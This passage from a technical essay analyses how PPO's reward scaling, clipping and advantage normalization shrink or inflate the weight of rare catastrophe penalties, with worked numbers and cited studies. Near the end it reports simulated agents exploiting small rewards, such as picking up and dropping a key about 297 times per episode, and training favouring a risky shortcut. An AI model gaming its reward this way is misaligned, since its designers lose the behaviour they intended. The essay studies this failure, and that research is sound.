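where "terminated" is 1 on the last step of an episode that reaches a true end, and 0 otherwise. The factor discards the rewards collected before the last step, but the code adds the last reward afterwards, and nothing clears it before the next episode begins. A terminal penalty of 1,000 therefore leaves R at −1,000. On the first step of the next episode R is about −990, then −980, and so on, although the new episode has nothing to do with the old one. If a time limit cuts the episode off instead, the whole sum carries over.

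Each of these values enters the variance. Their squares add up to

C² × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = C²/(1 − γ²),

which is about 50 × C² for γ = 0.99, where VecNormalize would add C² once. Half of this total has accumulated after about 35 steps, so even a fairly short next episode is enough to make a difference. In the running example, σ settles near 70 instead of 10 if episodes are long.

Whether this also happens with several environments in parallel depends on how they restart. Gymnasium's vector version resets the sum to zero at the end of an episode if the environment restarts within the same step. In the other automatic mode, the environment restarts on the following step. The wrapper leaves that step out of its statistics but keeps the old sum, so the terminal penalty again carries over into the next episode. The wrapper defaults to this second mode when an environment doesn't specify one.

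The release notes for Gymnasium 1.3.0, from April 2026, list a fix to make the vector version of the wrapper work identically to the single-environment one. The development version's documentation again describes a difference, saying that the single-environment wrapper carries the sum into the next episode "unless the episode terminates". In the code, the terminal reward carries over even when it does terminate.

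A penalty that does not end the episode has the same effect in every version. The effect is correct in this case, because the penalty belongs in the running sum of the steps that follow. The table compares the long-run results, assuming long episodes.

| Setup | σ | Deviation of ordinary returns after scaling | Penalty after scaling and any clipping | Effective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VecNormalize, penalty ends the episode | 10 | 0.10 | −10 | 100 |
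| VecNormalize, episode continues | 70 | 0.014 | −10 | 700 |
| NormalizeReward, sum set to zero at the end | 10 | 0.10 | −99.5 | 1,000 |
| NormalizeReward, penalty carried over | 70 | 0.014 | −14 | 1,000 |

In VecNormalize, the effective penalty changes by a factor of seven depending on whether a catastrophe ends the episode.

Gymnasium also has a separate wrapper, ClipReward, which can be applied before or after scaling. Scaling first and then clipping at 10 works much like VecNormalize. Clipping the raw rewards at 10 and then scaling keeps σ between 1.0 and about 1.2, depending on whether the penalty carries over, so ordinary rewards hardly shrink. But the effective penalty is only 10, whatever the designer set C to.

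Leaving out the clip also matters at the very start of training. The running statistics begin with a variance of 1 that counts as one ten-thousandth of a sample, so σ depends almost entirely on the first reward. A first reward of 1 is scaled to about 71 and a first reward of −1,000 to about −100, so an ordinary first step and a catastrophic one produce scaled rewards of similar size.

### Early catastrophes stay in the average

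PopArt's moving average forgets old targets at a fixed rate, but a count-weighted average never does. It only dilutes them. After K catastrophes in n samples, with the sum set to zero after each one,

σ² ≈ 1 + K × C²/n.

If the catastrophes then stop, the second term falls in proportion to 1/n, so halving it takes as many new samples as training has already used. With an exponential average, the same term is multiplied by 1 − β at every update. For β = 0.0001, it halves about every 6,900 updates, however long training has lasted.

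This matters because an untrained agent usually has more catastrophes than a trained one. Suppose the agent has 100 catastrophes in its first 100,000 steps, ten times the usual rate, and then learns to avoid them completely. The table shows σ under both kinds of average.

| Steps since training began | σ, count-weighted | σ, exponential with β = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32 | about 32 |
| 150,000 | 26 | 2.8 |
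| 200,000 | 22 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The exponential average has recovered after another 100,000 steps. The count-weighted average still divides ordinary rewards by 10 after a million steps, when the agent has been safe for nine tenths of its training. Its divisor doesn't fall to 2 until about 33 million steps, long after many experiments have stopped.

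Running several environments in parallel makes little difference. VecNormalize pools their sums into one estimate, so n counts samples from all of them, and a catastrophe in one environment shrinks the rewards in all the others. The effect of old catastrophes can also carry over to a second training run, because the wrapper's save function stores the running statistics and an engineer may load them to continue training. If the engineer starts with fresh statistics instead, the wrapper has to estimate the scale again, and according to Gymnasium's documentation, a new wrapper doesn't scale rewards correctly at first.

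In the steady state, the long memory helps by keeping σ from jumping at each catastrophe, so penalties and ordinary rewards are divided by nearly the same σ. In VecNormalize, the memory also affects the size of the penalty, because clipping limits the penalty to 10σ. In the table's example, the effective penalty would be about 100 for a catastrophe after a million steps, but only about 14 for one after 100 million steps.

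### Two experiments from 2020

Most of the evidence that reward scaling helps PPO comes from robot simulations. Two studies from 2020 examined the effect in some detail. Engstrom and colleagues tested four features of OpenAI's code: reward scaling, clipping of the critic's changes, a particular way of setting initial network weights, and a learning rate that decreases during training. They ran all 16 on/off combinations of these features on two tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, a humanoid and a two-legged walker. For each combination they tried a range of learning rates, kept the best one, and compared the final rewards of agents trained from five random seeds.

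Reward scaling, the initial weights and the decreasing learning rate each had a significant effect, and the best results required all three. Clipping the critic's changes, the fourth feature tested, did not stand out in the same way. Reward clipping was left out because extending the full comparison would have taken too much compute, so the results don't separate the benefit of dividing by σ from any effect of the limit at 10.

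Engstrom and colleagues also compared the full PPO code with a minimal version that lacked all the additions, which gives an idea of how much these features matter together. They trained at least 80 agents per result.

| Task | Full PPO code | Minimal PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,292 | 2,735 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 |

The full code scored about 17 to 20 percent higher, but this is the combined effect of several changes, including reward scaling.

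In the other study, *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) tested whether the scale needs to adapt by replacing the running estimate with a constant. They compared the two on MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs of a million steps each, and the constant did as well. Some kind of scaling was still important, and it more than doubled the average reward on the humanoid, walker and hopper.

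Hsu and colleagues hypothesize that scaling helps because, at the start of training, unscaled rewards can be much larger than a newly initialized critic's predictions and so dominate the advantage estimates. They plotted the advantages from the first 100 steps on the three tasks where scaling helped most. The distribution was uneven without scaling and smoother and more centered with it. They leave open whether better initialization of the critic would have the same effect.

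If they are right, running reward scaling helps mainly by getting the rewards to roughly the right size at the beginning. Its continued adaptation, which lets a penalty inflate σ, contributes little on these tasks. But neither study included rare, extreme penalties, so neither tested how a constant scale performs with them.

In the running example, a constant σ of 1 would leave ordinary rewards at full size no matter how many catastrophes occurred, and the size of the penalty would depend only on the clip. Without a clip, both networks would receive the full −1,000, which risks the unstable training that people normalize to avoid. With the usual limit of 10, the effective penalty would be 10, a tenth of its value under the running estimate.

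## What happens inside a batch that contains a catastrophe?

Per-batch advantage normalization is the last rescaling before the policy update. Unlike PopArt and running reward scaling, it estimates the scale σ from the current batch alone, so a catastrophe does not affect σ in later batches. But the catastrophe is one of only a few dozen samples in its own batch, so it changes that batch's σ much more than it would change a running estimate.

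The operation takes one line of code. In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, it is

advantage ← (advantage − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation + 0.00000001).

The tiny constant prevents division by zero and does not matter in what follows. By default, the batch is a shuffled minibatch of 64 samples from a rollout of 2,048. This step does not apply to the critic's targets.

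### One outlier among N advantages

Suppose that one of the N advantages in a batch equals −C, and that the other N − 1 have mean 0 and standard deviation s. The batch mean is then −C/N, and the squared deviations from it add up to

(N − 1)s² + C² − C²/N = (N − 1)(s² + C²/N).

Dividing by N gives the variance:

σ² = (N − 1)/N × (s² + C²/N).

The penalty lies C − C/N below the mean, so its normalized value is

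−C √(N − 1) / √(C² + N s²).

When C is much larger than s√N, the second term under the root is negligible and C cancels out. The normalized penalty then approaches −√(N − 1), and the normalized value of every other sample in the batch approaches +1/√(N − 1). For N = 64, these limits are −7.94 and +0.126.

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves both limits for groups of language-model answers, where the same formula applies to rewards. It also proves that the normalized differences among the other samples shrink to zero, and that no normalized value can exceed √(N − 1) in magnitude. This last result, known as Samuelson's inequality, holds for any set of N numbers. PopArt's bound has the same form, and setting its step size β to 1/N gives √(N − 1).

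Stable-Baselines3 divides the squared deviations by N − 1 instead of N. This simplifies the variance to s² + C²/N and slightly lowers the limit for 64 samples, to 7.875. The table uses this version for a minibatch of 64 with s = 1. The last column assumes that ordinary advantages are normally distributed.

| Penalty C | σ | Normalized penalty | Distance from the average ordinary action | Ordinary differences shrink by a factor of | Ordinary actions with a positive advantage |
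|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | −6.15 | 6.25 | 1.6 | 56% |
| 100 | 12.5 | −7.85 | 7.97 | 12.5 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 125 | −7.87 | 8.00 | 125 | practically all |

Raising the penalty C from 100 to 1,000 barely changes its normalized value, but it makes the normalized differences between ordinary actions ten times smaller. The same scaling applies when an earlier step in the pipeline changes C. If VecNormalize's clip cuts the effective penalty from 1,000 to 100, the catastrophe's normalized value is still nearly −8, but the differences between ordinary actions in its minibatch are ten times larger than they would be without the clip.

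Within the batch, the penalty is still a thousand times the standard deviation of the ordinary samples, because the code subtracts one number from every sample and divides them all by another. The imbalance arises between batches. An ordinary advantage of 1 stays at about 1 in a minibatch with no penalty, while a penalty of 1,000 shrinks to about 8 in the minibatch that contains it.

Normalization also limits how much a catastrophe can lengthen an update. In Stable-Baselines3's version, the squares of the 64 normalized advantages always add up to 63. In a minibatch without a catastrophe, this total is spread across all the samples, but a penalty of 1,000 accounts for 62 of the 63. If the gradients of different samples are similar in length and point in unrelated directions, both kinds of minibatch produce updates of roughly the same length, and the catastrophe mainly changes the update's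 direction.

The more catastrophes a minibatch contains, the smaller the normalized penalty for each one. If k of N samples carry the same huge penalty, the normalized value of each approaches −√((N − k)/k). For N = 64, this is about −5.6 with two catastrophes and −3.9 with four. An agent that fails often therefore gets a smaller normalized penalty per failure than one that fails rarely.

### Ordinary mistakes get a positive advantage

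With C = 1,000, the batch mean falls by C/N, or 15.6. An ordinary action falls below that mean only if it is more than 15 standard deviations worse than the critic expected. Normalization turns a good ordinary action's advantage of +1 into +0.133 and a poor one's advantage of −1 into +0.117, so both updates make the action more likely.

This might seem to reinforce bad actions, but on average it doesn't. Suppose that in some state the policy takes action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1. With a standard softmax output, each sample of A pushes the policy towards A with a strength proportional to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Each sample of B pushes it towards B with a strength proportional to 0.9. A comes up nine times as often, so equal positive advantages cancel:

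0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The same is true for any number of actions, because their probabilities must add up to 1. Adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change the expected update, as long as the constant doesn't depend on the actions.

In a single batch, however, the cancellation is imperfect. Some actions are sampled more often than expected, and the constant then makes them more likely even if they are no better than the others. With C = 1,000, each ordinary action gets the same +0.125 plus an individual part of about 0.008. Only the individual part distinguishes good ordinary actions from bad ones, and the noise from the constant is about 16 times as strong as the noise from that part.

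PPO makes this noise worse by reusing its data. Ten passes over the same rollout repeat chance imbalances that ten fresh rollouts would average out.

The constant also depends slightly on the actions, because the batch mean includes each sample's own advantage. For independent samples, this only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/N, a reduction of 1.6 percent for a minibatch of 64. Dividing by σ is more harmful, but the consequences only become visible over many batches.

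### GAE spreads the penalty over many minibatches

GAE also lowers the advantages of the actions leading up to a penalty, so a catastrophe can affect more than one of the 32 minibatches in each pass, whereas a lone outlier would affect only one. With γλ = 0.9405 and a critic that predicted nothing unusual, an action k steps before a penalty of 1,000 receives an advantage of about −1,000 × 0.9405^k.

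An advantage of −8 is enough to matter in a minibatch of 64, because it adds 8²/64 = 1 to the variance, as much as all the ordinary samples together. The penalty gives each of the last 79 actions before it a negative advantage larger than 8 in magnitude, as long as the episode and the rollout reach back that far.

PPO shuffles individual samples, so the 79 actions scatter across the minibatches. On average, 29.5 of the 32 minibatches receive at least one. About half of the minibatches contain an advantage of −275 or worse, which raises σ to about 34 or more. One catastrophe can therefore suppress the ordinary signal in nearly the whole rollout.

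Shuffling also makes an action's normalized advantage vary widely between passes, because PPO reshuffles before each one. An action 40 steps before the catastrophe has an advantage of about −86, compared with −1,000 for the last action. If its minibatch contains no other large advantage, its normalized value is −7.84, nearly the same as the last action would get. If it shares a minibatch with the last action, its normalized value is only about −0.55. In roughly 28 percent of passes, its minibatch contains none of the 40 actions closer to the catastrophe.

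A penalty spreads to far fewer actions when many environments run in parallel for a few steps each. The base configuration of Andrychowicz and colleagues collects 2,048 steps from 256 environments, which is eight consecutive steps from each. A penalty then reaches at most eight actions in that rollout, and shuffling spreads them across about seven minibatches. Earlier actions are penalized only if the critic has learned to predict the danger.

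Another option is to keep each run of consecutive steps together. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested two versions of this, which in their setup would confine a catastrophe to a single minibatch. On their ordinary tasks, however, shuffling individual steps and recomputing the advantages before every pass worked best. Recomputing keeps the advantages up to date with the critic, but the steps penalized for the catastrophe are still spread across minibatches.

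### What changes when the critic predicts the danger

All of this assumes that the critic had not predicted the penalty. Suppose a robot steps onto ice, after which a fall is certain, and the penalty of 1,000 arrives with its 20th action on the ice. With an untrained critic, those 20 actions get advantages ranging from −312 for the first to −1,000 for the last. Stepping onto the ice was the only real mistake, but its advantage is just −293.

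A well-trained critic predicts a return of about −826 as soon as the robot is on the ice. The step onto the ice now gets an advantage of −818, and the 20 actions that could not change the outcome get about zero. The penalty is now assigned to the right action, but the batch still contains an outlier. If either −293 or −818 is the only large advantage in its minibatch, normalization turns it into about −7.87, which removes most of the difference in size between them.

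Even a good critic cannot remove the outlier if the outcome depends on chance. In a state where the robot falls half the time, the correct prediction is about −500, so a fall produces an advantage of −500 and an escape produces one of +500. The escape is also an outlier, and it raises the mean of its minibatch enough that nearly all the ordinary actions there receive a negative advantage after normalization.

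The critic helps when warning signs precede a catastrophe. The running example is the extreme case, with no warning signs. Every step carries the same 1-in-10,000 risk, so the critic can't predict which one will go wrong. Even if it correctly includes an expected penalty of 0.1 for the next step, a catastrophe still has an advantage of −999.9.

### Normalizing a minibatch or the whole rollout

Some implementations compute the mean and standard deviation once for the whole rollout. With 2,048 samples, this raises the maximum size of a single outlier's normalized advantage to about 45, from about 8 with per-minibatch normalization. A lone advantage of −1,000 raises σ to about 22, so ordinary differences shrink 22-fold throughout the rollout. Per-minibatch normalization would shrink them 125-fold in one minibatch without affecting the other 31.

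GAE usually spreads the penalty, which raises the whole-rollout σ further, to about 65. The table compares the two methods for the same catastrophe. The minibatch column assumes that no other action in the minibatch is affected.

| Steps before the last action | Advantage from GAE | Normalized in a minibatch of 64 | Normalized over 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | −7.87 | −15.4 |
| 10 | −541 | −7.87 | −8.3 |
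| 40 | −86 | −7.84 | −1.2 |
| 60 | −25 | −7.51 | −0.3 |
| 80 | −7.4 | −5.34 | +0.01 |
| 100 | −2.2 | −2.06 | +0.09 |

Normalizing over the whole rollout keeps the penalties in proportion, apart from a common shift that matters for the most distant actions. The catastrophe lowers the rollout's mean advantage by about 8, so after the mean is subtracted, an action 80 steps earlier has a slightly positive advantage. Normalizing each minibatch separately can give an action 60 steps earlier almost the same penalty as the last action before the catastrophe, although GAE assigned it only a fortieth as much.

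Normalizing over the whole rollout therefore seems better when GAE has spread a penalty widely, because it treats every step consistently and per-minibatch normalization would leave only two or three minibatches unaffected anyway. The choice is less clear with very short runs of consecutive steps, where normalizing each minibatch preserves most of the ordinary signal, while a single rollout-wide σ shrinks all of it.

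Libraries differ in how they normalize advantages by default. OpenAI's reference code normalizes each minibatch separately, a detail ICLR Blog Track emphasizes because readers might expect normalization over the whole batch. Stable-Baselines3 does the same but lets users turn it off. In RLlib, Ray's reinforcement learning library, the older API standardizes advantages over the whole training batch, 4,000 steps by default, before splitting it into minibatches of 128. TorchRL's advantage estimator has an option to standardize, which PyTorch's *GAE* documentation page lists as off by default.

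RLlib sets λ to 1 by default. With γ = 0.99, an unpredicted penalty of 1,000 then lowers the advantages of the last 481 actions by more than 8, instead of the last 79, if the episode is long enough. Over a batch of 4,000 steps, σ rises to about 109 and the last action's normalized advantage is about −8.9. That is hardly larger in magnitude than in a minibatch of 64, although the batch is more than 60 times as large.

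An engineer who moves an agent from one library to another may therefore change the weight of the catastrophe penalty without changing the reward.

### Does normalization help on ordinary tasks?

The evidence for keeping advantage normalization comes from tasks without extreme penalties, and even there the results are mixed. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it made little difference. For each task, they sampled 2,000 random combinations of settings, including the learning rate and whether to normalize advantages, and trained three agents with each combination. They then compared the 95th percentile of performance with and without normalization to estimate what a modest search for good settings would achieve.

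That experiment used no entropy bonus for the advantages to compete with, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) trained PPO on five simulated robot tasks with 625 combinations of four settings: the learning rates of the policy and the critic, the weight of the entropy bonus, and λ. They ran each combination 200 times on each task, for 3 million steps per run, without reward scaling or clipping. Across all the variants of PPO, they did more than 4.3 million runs.

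They measured each variant's performance with the best settings for each task, and its sensitivity, meaning how much of that performance it lost when all five tasks had to share one combination of settings. Per-minibatch advantage normalization improved the tuned performance and increased sensitivity by a smaller amount. This contradicts the common view that normalization helps because it makes PPO easier to tune. The gain suggests that normalization can help more than Andrychowicz and colleagues found, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the entropy bonus.

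Per-minibatch normalization helped most on a task with a rare reward of ordinary size. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained PPO on DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent receives a reward only at the goal, between 0.1 and 1 depending on how quickly it gets there. Metoyer trained 20 agents with normalization and 20 without, for 2 million steps each, and counted the task as solved if an agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes near the end of training. Eleven agents with normalization solved it, and none without it did.

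One possible reason is that normalization can enlarge a rare advantage. Suppose that ordinary advantages have a standard deviation of 0.01 because almost nothing happens, and that one sample in a minibatch of 64 has an advantage of 0.6 because the agent reached the goal. Normalization raises that advantage to nearly 8, about 13 times its original size, which would help it outweigh an entropy bonus of fixed size. By contrast, normalization shrinks a penalty of 1,000 to the same magnitude of about 8.

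The result reversed when Metoyer added a second source of reward. The agent had three simulated needs that grew over time, and it earned small rewards for relieving them by seeing new views, picking up objects or opening doors. When the needs grew quickly, all 20 agents without normalization solved the task, but only 11 of the 20 with normalization did. Nine of the agents with normalization kept repeating rewarded actions, such as picking up and dropping the key, while none of the agents without it did. Metoyer had not predicted this effect, but after first seeing it, registered it as a prediction and confirmed it with new runs. When the needs grew more slowly, all 20 agents in each group solved the task.

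Metoyer's results do not settle why normalization encouraged this behavior. It may have done so because it enlarges the small rewards in every minibatch without a goal reward and limits the goal reward to about 8 in the others. If so, the same mechanism would favor small, frequent rewards over a rare penalty. But leaving out normalization does not always prevent such loops. When Metoyer gave a fixed bonus for every pick-up, all 20 agents without normalization exploited it, with about 297 pick-ups per episode.

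## When is ordinary reward drowned, and when does the penalty lose weight?

The number of catastrophes in a normalization window mainly determines which of the two failures occurs. A window of N samples, each with probability p of being a catastrophe, contains N × p catastrophes on average. In the running example, that is 0.0064 for a minibatch of 64 samples and about 6.6 for a batch of 65,536.

The calculations below assume independent samples. Ordinary advantages have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each catastrophe has an advantage of −1,000, and PPO normalizes every window by its own mean and standard deviation.

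### Few or many catastrophes per window

With N = 64, about 99.4 percent of windows contain no catastrophe. Their σ is close to 1, so ordinary advantages keep their size. In a window that contains one, σ jumps to about 125 and the penalty shrinks to about 8, roughly √N. Over many updates, a catastrophe therefore counts as 8 standard deviations of the ordinary signal instead of 1,000.

With N = 65,536, almost every window contains several catastrophes, usually four to nine, and σ is mostly between 8 and 12. PPO then divides penalties and ordinary advantages by nearly the same number. The penalty keeps about nine tenths of its relative weight, but an ordinary advantage of 1 shrinks to about 0.1.

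In a window of intermediate size, k catastrophes give σ ≈ √(1 + kC²/N), where k follows a Poisson distribution with mean N × p. The effective penalty is C times the average of 1/σ over catastrophes, divided by the average of 1/σ over ordinary samples. The two averages differ because each catastrophe adds one to k in its own window.

| Window N | Catastrophes per window, N × p | Windows without any | Average size of an ordinary advantage of 1 | Effective penalty |
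|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0064 | 99.4% | 0.99 | 8 |
| 2,048 | 0.2 | 81% | 0.82 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.42 | 180 |
| 65,536 | 6.6 | 0.1% | 0.11 | 900 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically none | 0.10 | 995 |

If C is well below √N, a single catastrophe barely changes σ, so the penalty keeps its weight. The ordinary signal can still shrink, because σ approaches √(1 + pC²) in large windows, and this limit doesn't depend on N. The penalty and the ordinary signal both keep most of their weight only if pC² is also well below 1.

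*SeeUPO* (2026) proves that normalizing a whole batch by one mean and one standard deviation leaves the best policy for that batch unchanged, whereas factors that vary between groups of samples can change it. This fits the lower rows of the table. The proof covers one batch at a time, so it gives little assurance when σ is 1 in most batches and 125 in a few. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that small minibatches give noisy statistics, which is one reason PPO often trains more stably with large rollouts.

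Real samples are not independent. GAE passes a penalty back to dozens of earlier actions, and shuffling then spreads those actions across nearly all of the rollout's minibatches. But about four in five rollouts of 2,048 steps contain no catastrophe, so their ordinary advantages keep their full size. The imbalance between data with and without catastrophes remains, but it is now between rollouts rather than between minibatches.

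### A shortcut that training should reject

Suppose each use of a shortcut gains the agent 0.05 in reward and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.001. With a penalty of C = 1,000, the expected loss is 1, twenty times the gain, so the agent should avoid the shortcut. With an effective penalty of 8, the expected loss in the policy update is only 0.008, which is less than the gain, so training favors the shortcut.

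In a window of N = 64, the effective penalty stays at about 8 however large C gets. It would have to exceed 0.05/0.001 = 50 to make the shortcut unattractive.

### Does the ordinary signal really drown?

In the large windows, normalization shrinks everything about tenfold, including the penalty. This may be harmless, because most PPO code uses Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the optimizer, points out that multiplying all gradients by a constant leaves the steps unchanged. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same property for algorithms such as PPO. If the loss contained only the policy term, normalizing over a large window would be nearly the same as not normalizing.

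But the entropy bonus doesn't shrink with the policy term, so at σ = 10 it has about ten times as much influence relative to the advantages.

An experiment on cyber defense suggests that the scale of the penalties can matter. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) trained PPO agents with Adam to protect a simulated company network, where every reward is a penalty between 0.1 and 10. They multiplied the penalties by fixed factors, trained 15 agents for each version, and scored them all on the original scale.

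| Penalties during training | Score against an attacker that explores the network |
|---|---|
| Original | −17.0 |
| All multiplied by 10 | −17.2 |
| All divided by 10 | −43.7 |
| Only the larger ones multiplied by 10 | −42.2 |

The agents did far worse when every penalty was divided by 10, even though this doesn't change which policy is best. A plausible cause is that the entropy weight stayed at 0.01, although Bates and colleagues attribute slow learning with small penalties to a weak signal. In the last row, the smallest penalties stayed at 0.1 while the others grew, which looks like drowning. But this also changed the objective, so a lower score on the original scale doesn't prove that learning failed. All four versions ended up with similar scores against a second attacker, which knew the layout of the network.

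Numerical limits are a smaller worry. Adam adds a tiny constant, ε, to its divisor, so its steps shrink once gradients are no larger than ε. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports this problem with very small gradients and avoids it with an ε of 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. In policy-gradient training, *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) found that Adam at its default ε of 10⁻⁸ counteracted much of a deliberate damping of the gradients. A tenfold reduction would rarely bring gradients near ε. Reward scale can still affect Adam in practice. *ClipUp* (2020) multiplied and divided the rewards of a lunar-landing task by 1,000 and found that the effect on Adam depended on its step size.

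Noise is the more serious problem, and rescaling by a constant doesn't remove it. At full weight, catastrophes contribute about 100 to the variance of each sample's advantage, while the ordinary signal contributes 1. Averaging n samples leaves an error of about √(101/n), so the agent needs about 40,000 samples to estimate an ordinary advantage to within 0.05, compared with 400 if there were no catastrophes. This noise drowns the ordinary signal with or without normalization.

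*Two is better than one* (2026) measured a similar imbalance between two rewards in language-model training. When the system added the rewards and then standardized the sum, the gradient from the less variable reward was 10 to 20 times weaker than the gradient from the other reward throughout training. Standardizing the sum did not correct the difference in spread between the two rewards.

Even a steady σ can be too large for some important steps. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) shows that when episodes have a fixed length, returns usually vary more at early steps because they sum more future rewards. Using a single σ for all steps then weakens the signal at the last step, where satisfying the constraints matters most.

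Small windows remove most of the noise from catastrophes only by removing most of the penalty. At an effective penalty of 8, catastrophes add 0.0064 to the variance, but their average effect per step falls from 0.1 to 0.0008, which is hard to detect amid the noise of the ordinary signal. That average effect is as large as its standard error only after about 1.6 million samples, including about 156 catastrophes. At full weight, this takes about 10,000 samples, including about one catastrophe.

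*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) analyzes the second kind of noise, using a gradient estimate in which only a fraction ρ of the samples carries useful information. If informative and uninformative samples have squared gradients of similar size, the variance is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the estimate ignored the uninformative ones. For events that occur once in a million samples, this factor is a million. A huge penalty avoids this problem by making the rare gradients much larger than the others, but normalizing over small windows largely undoes that advantage.

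### What happens as the agent learns to avoid catastrophes

The catastrophe rate p falls as the agent improves, and N × p falls with it, so the effective penalty can change during training even if the settings stay the same.

In the shortcut example, we assume that the shortcut is the only source of catastrophes and that the code normalizes advantages over a whole rollout of 2,048 steps.

| Share of steps on which the agent takes the shortcut | N × p | Effective penalty | Expected loss per use (the gain is 0.05) |
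|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 180 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 52 | 0.052 |
| 7% | 0.14 | 50 | 0.050 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 46 | 0.046 |

At first, the penalty is strong enough to teach the agent to avoid the shortcut. But as catastrophes become rarer, each one counts for less. Once the agent takes the shortcut on fewer than about 7 percent of steps, the expected loss drops below the gain, and training pushes the shortcut rate back up. In this idealized calculation, the rate settles near 7 percent, which produces a catastrophe about every 14,000 steps. The best policy would have none. A larger C leaves the shortcut rate almost unchanged.

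As p approaches zero, the effective penalty approaches C/√(1 + C²/N), or about √N when C is much larger than √N. Discouraging this shortcut completely requires an effective penalty above 50, so the window needs more than 50² = 2,500 samples. With N = 65,536, the effective penalty falls from about 990 to about 250 as the agent improves, which is still well above 50. But discouraging a shortcut with the same gain and a risk of 1 in 10,000 requires an effective penalty of 500, and at C = 1,000 the window would need more than 330,000 samples.

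Even without advantage normalization, Adam can limit the effect of a rare penalty, because it scales each update using a running average of squared gradients. With the usual decay of 0.999, this average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, or 64,000 samples with minibatches of 64. In the running example, those samples include about six catastrophes, so Adam's divisor is fairly steady. If the rate falls to 1 in a million, most stretches of that length contain no catastrophes, and each one that occurs produces an isolated spike in the gradient. According to *Adam*, a spike that follows a run of zero gradients can move a weight by only about three times the optimizer's step size, however large the spike is.

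The ordinary signal also changes during training. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) notes that advantages should shrink towards zero as the policy approaches its best, but that normalization keeps enlarging what remains, including estimation noise. In its experiments, removing the normalization improved validation results. A rare penalty adds another problem, because the limit of about 8 is measured in standard deviations of the ordinary signal. If that standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1, the limit falls to about 0.8 in the original units of reward, while the shortcut still gains 0.05.

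A frequent penalty can instead dominate the normalized signal. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) finds that this happens in language-model agents when the main reward stops varying within a group of answers but a penalty still varies. A catastrophe that almost never occurs can't do this, since most windows contain no penalty for normalization to enlarge.

The best window for the critic may also change during training. *EasyPPO* (2026) split batches of 512 into different numbers of minibatches. With more, smaller minibatches, the critic began to make useful predictions sooner, apparently because gradient limits could contain outliers more precisely. Later in training, four or eight minibatches gave better predictions, which fits a growing need to average out noise.

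### Running reward scaling followed by batch normalization

Many PPO systems first divide rewards by a running standard deviation and then normalize the advantages in each batch. If the running scale is steady and the critic has adjusted to it, the second step cancels the first step's effect on the policy update. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) illustrates this with four advantages of 0, 0, ε and 2ε, which normalize to the same values as 0, 0, 1 and 2. The ordinary signal in the policy update is therefore equally strong whether the running scale is 1 or 100.

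The effect of clipping doesn't cancel out, because clipping shrinks the penalty but not the ordinary rewards. If a catastrophe ends the episode and the running scale is about 10, as assumed in the table, a limit of 10 on scaled rewards reduces the penalty from 1,000 to about 100 in the original units.

| Normalization | Effective penalty, N = 64 | Effective penalty, N = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization alone | 8 | 900 |
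| Reward scaling without a clip, then batch normalization | 8 | 900 |
| Reward scaling with a clip at 10, then batch normalization | 8 | 96 |

Batch normalization limits the effective penalty in the small window, where the clip makes no visible difference to it. In the large window, the clip limits the penalty, but the ordinary signal shrinks by a factor of only 1.4 instead of about 10. If the catastrophe rate falls to 1 in a million, the effective penalty in the large window eventually drops to about 14 with the clip and 260 without it.

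Batch normalization also doesn't correct the critic's errors after the running scale changes. Those errors are already in the advantages, so they are normalized together with the real differences between actions. Batch normalization doesn't correct a change of scale in the middle of a rollout either, because rewards before and after the change have different divisors.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that such combinations can conflict even without rare catastrophes. In its PPO experiments on language models, training converged either with reward scaling and clipping of the critic's changes, or with only normalization and clipping of rewards and advantages. The paper advises against mixing the two sets.

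### Power shutoffs under wildfire risk

Electric utilities sometimes switch off power lines in dangerous weather to keep them from starting wildfires. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Raut, Zhao and Moreira, 2026) trains PPO agents to make these decisions on two simulated distribution networks. Each hour for 24 hours, the agent chooses which switchable lines to energize. Its reward is minus the cost of energy, switching and unserved demand. Lines in the fire zone may fail, with a probability that depends on how much power they carry. Hours with failures can cost orders of magnitude more than ordinary ones.

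To handle these extremes, Raut and colleagues subtract each day's mean reward from that day's 24 rewards and divide by the day's standard deviation before computing advantages with GAE. However bad one hour is, its normalized reward can't fall below −√23, or about −4.8. A day is also a short window for events this rare. Their trained agents average between 0.2 and 0.34 line failures per day, so most days have none.

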